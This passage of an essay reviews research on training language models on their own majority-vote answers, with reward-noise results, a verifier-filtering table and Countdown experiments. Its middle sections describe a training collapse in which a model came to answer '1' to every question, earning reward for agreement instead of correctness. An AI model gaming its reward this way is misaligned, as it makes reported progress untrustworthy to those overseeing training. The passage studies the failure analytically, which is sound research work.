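Wilson and colleagues confirmed that flipping 20% of rewards at random left the direction unchanged in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they instead flipped 20% by a rule based on response length, the cosine similarity with the correct direction fell from 1 to 0.29. Across five models at the start of training, the errors in majority rewards behaved like random errors.

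However, majority voting could already have supplied most of the gain. On MATH-500, 20 steps of training on majority answers raised single-sample accuracy by 23.7 points but raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6. Training on true answers raised single-sample accuracy by 26.2 points and vote accuracy by 9.9.

### The case against

The objection that voting needs no judgment also applies to much of the gain from training. He and colleagues work out what happens on a single question if the leading answer has probability p and the reward stays fixed. Training to the optimum would change that probability to

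$$p'=\frac{kp}{kp+1-p},\qquad k=e^{1/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If k is 2, repeated updates raise a leading answer from 40% to 57%, 73% and 84%. The formula is the same whether that answer is right or wrong. It could even update a plain table of answer probabilities, which would become more accurate on every question where the leading answer was correct.

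The 13 repaired votes show that the model generalises from its training, since a lookup table would not improve on questions outside it. But the model can generalise even when the majority votes it trains on are wrong. He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 questions chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong. Almost all the labels were wrong throughout training, yet accuracy improved on two other sets of contest problems.

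The largest gains reported here come from Qwen models, which may be unusual. Wilson and colleagues point out that these models benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness. Part of the gain may also come from better formatting. When Song and colleagues trained two Qwen-1.5 models on outputs that had passed the models' own checks, the trained models were more accurate than those outputs because they had learned to put answers in the required format. Higher accuracy after training on votes is therefore weak evidence that the votes were informative, and even weaker evidence that the model can judge answers.

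### What the collapse settles

The collapse on DAPO shows that the reward measures agreement rather than correctness. This is consistent with the broad definition, because once every output is 1, the vote is no more accurate than a single output and the gap is zero. But detecting that the gap has closed requires an answer key. The reward rises both when the model learns to solve problems and when it answers 1 regardless of the problem, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the vote identifies correct solutions.

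In a further experiment, Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on each training question and kept the majority answers as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. With fixed labels, answering 1 earns a reward only where the original majority answer was 1. The original votes therefore contained a usable training signal, and the collapse came from letting the model redefine the correct answers as it changed.

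Reinforcing each question's original majority answer would bring single-sample accuracy to the level of the original vote, which is usually an improvement, so it would not produce this collapse either. Something close to this happened when Shafayat and colleagues trained and tested a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on one answer per problem for nearly all of them, and accuracy stayed high. The model trained on DAPO must have abandoned its original majority answer on most questions to end up answering 1 everywhere. A push towards the same answer on every question is the kind of shared error that does not cancel across a batch, although Wilson and colleagues did not study runs long enough to test this.

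The collapse only partly supports the narrow definition. It confirms that a majority vote can't replace a judgment of whether an answer is correct. But it doesn't show whether the model could have judged its own answers, because the training never required it to. A model that could recognize that the answer 1 was wrong would have received the same rewards.

### Adding the model's own verdicts

In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared majority rewards alone with majority rewards filtered by the same model's verdicts. In the filtered version, the model judges a sample of the solutions that reached the majority answer, and the question stays in training only if more than half the verdicts are positive. The model also trains as a judge, without an answer key, learning to approve solutions with the majority answer and reject a solution with the least common answer.

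The table shows average single-sample accuracy in per cent over three sets of mathematics problems and GPQA.

| Model | Before training | Majority rewards | Majority rewards filtered by verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4 | 33.1 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

Majority rewards alone produced 60% to 83% of the total gain. Filtering contributed at most the rest, since the filtered version also trained the model to judge and correct solutions.

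The two signals differed most later in training. With majority rewards alone, the share of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's outputs that received the same reward an answer key would have given fell from about 95% to 80%. With filtering, it stayed above 90%. When the majority answer is wrong, most rewards can still be right if the model's mistakes are scattered. Suppose 8 of 32 outputs share a wrong answer, 4 are correct and 20 have other wrong answers. Those 20 correctly receive a reward of zero. If training then concentrates 30 of the 32 outputs on the shared wrong answer and the other two have different wrong answers, only those two rewards are right.

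Before training, the three models' verdicts on their own MATH-500 solutions were correct 55.8%, 57.0% and 54.0% of the time. This was little or no better than giving every solution the same verdict, which would have scored about 53.5%, 57.3% and 50.1%. After training, the verdicts were correct 81.2%, 77.2% and 86.5% of the time, well above what a constant verdict would score. On AIME 2024, however, Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts after training were correct only 58.8% of the time, while rejecting every solution would have scored about 85%.

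The success of these trained verifiers gives some support to the broad view, because the models learned to judge answers using labels from their own votes. A model could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones by training on agreement among its answers, even though counting them had not required that ability.

Verdicts can also serve as the only reward. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Verdict accuracy dropped around step 200, when the model had begun to get wrong solutions approved, but then recovered while true accuracy kept rising. They did not test majority rewards on the same puzzles. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. Checking a Countdown solution takes simple arithmetic, which gives verdicts an advantage they lack on contest problems.
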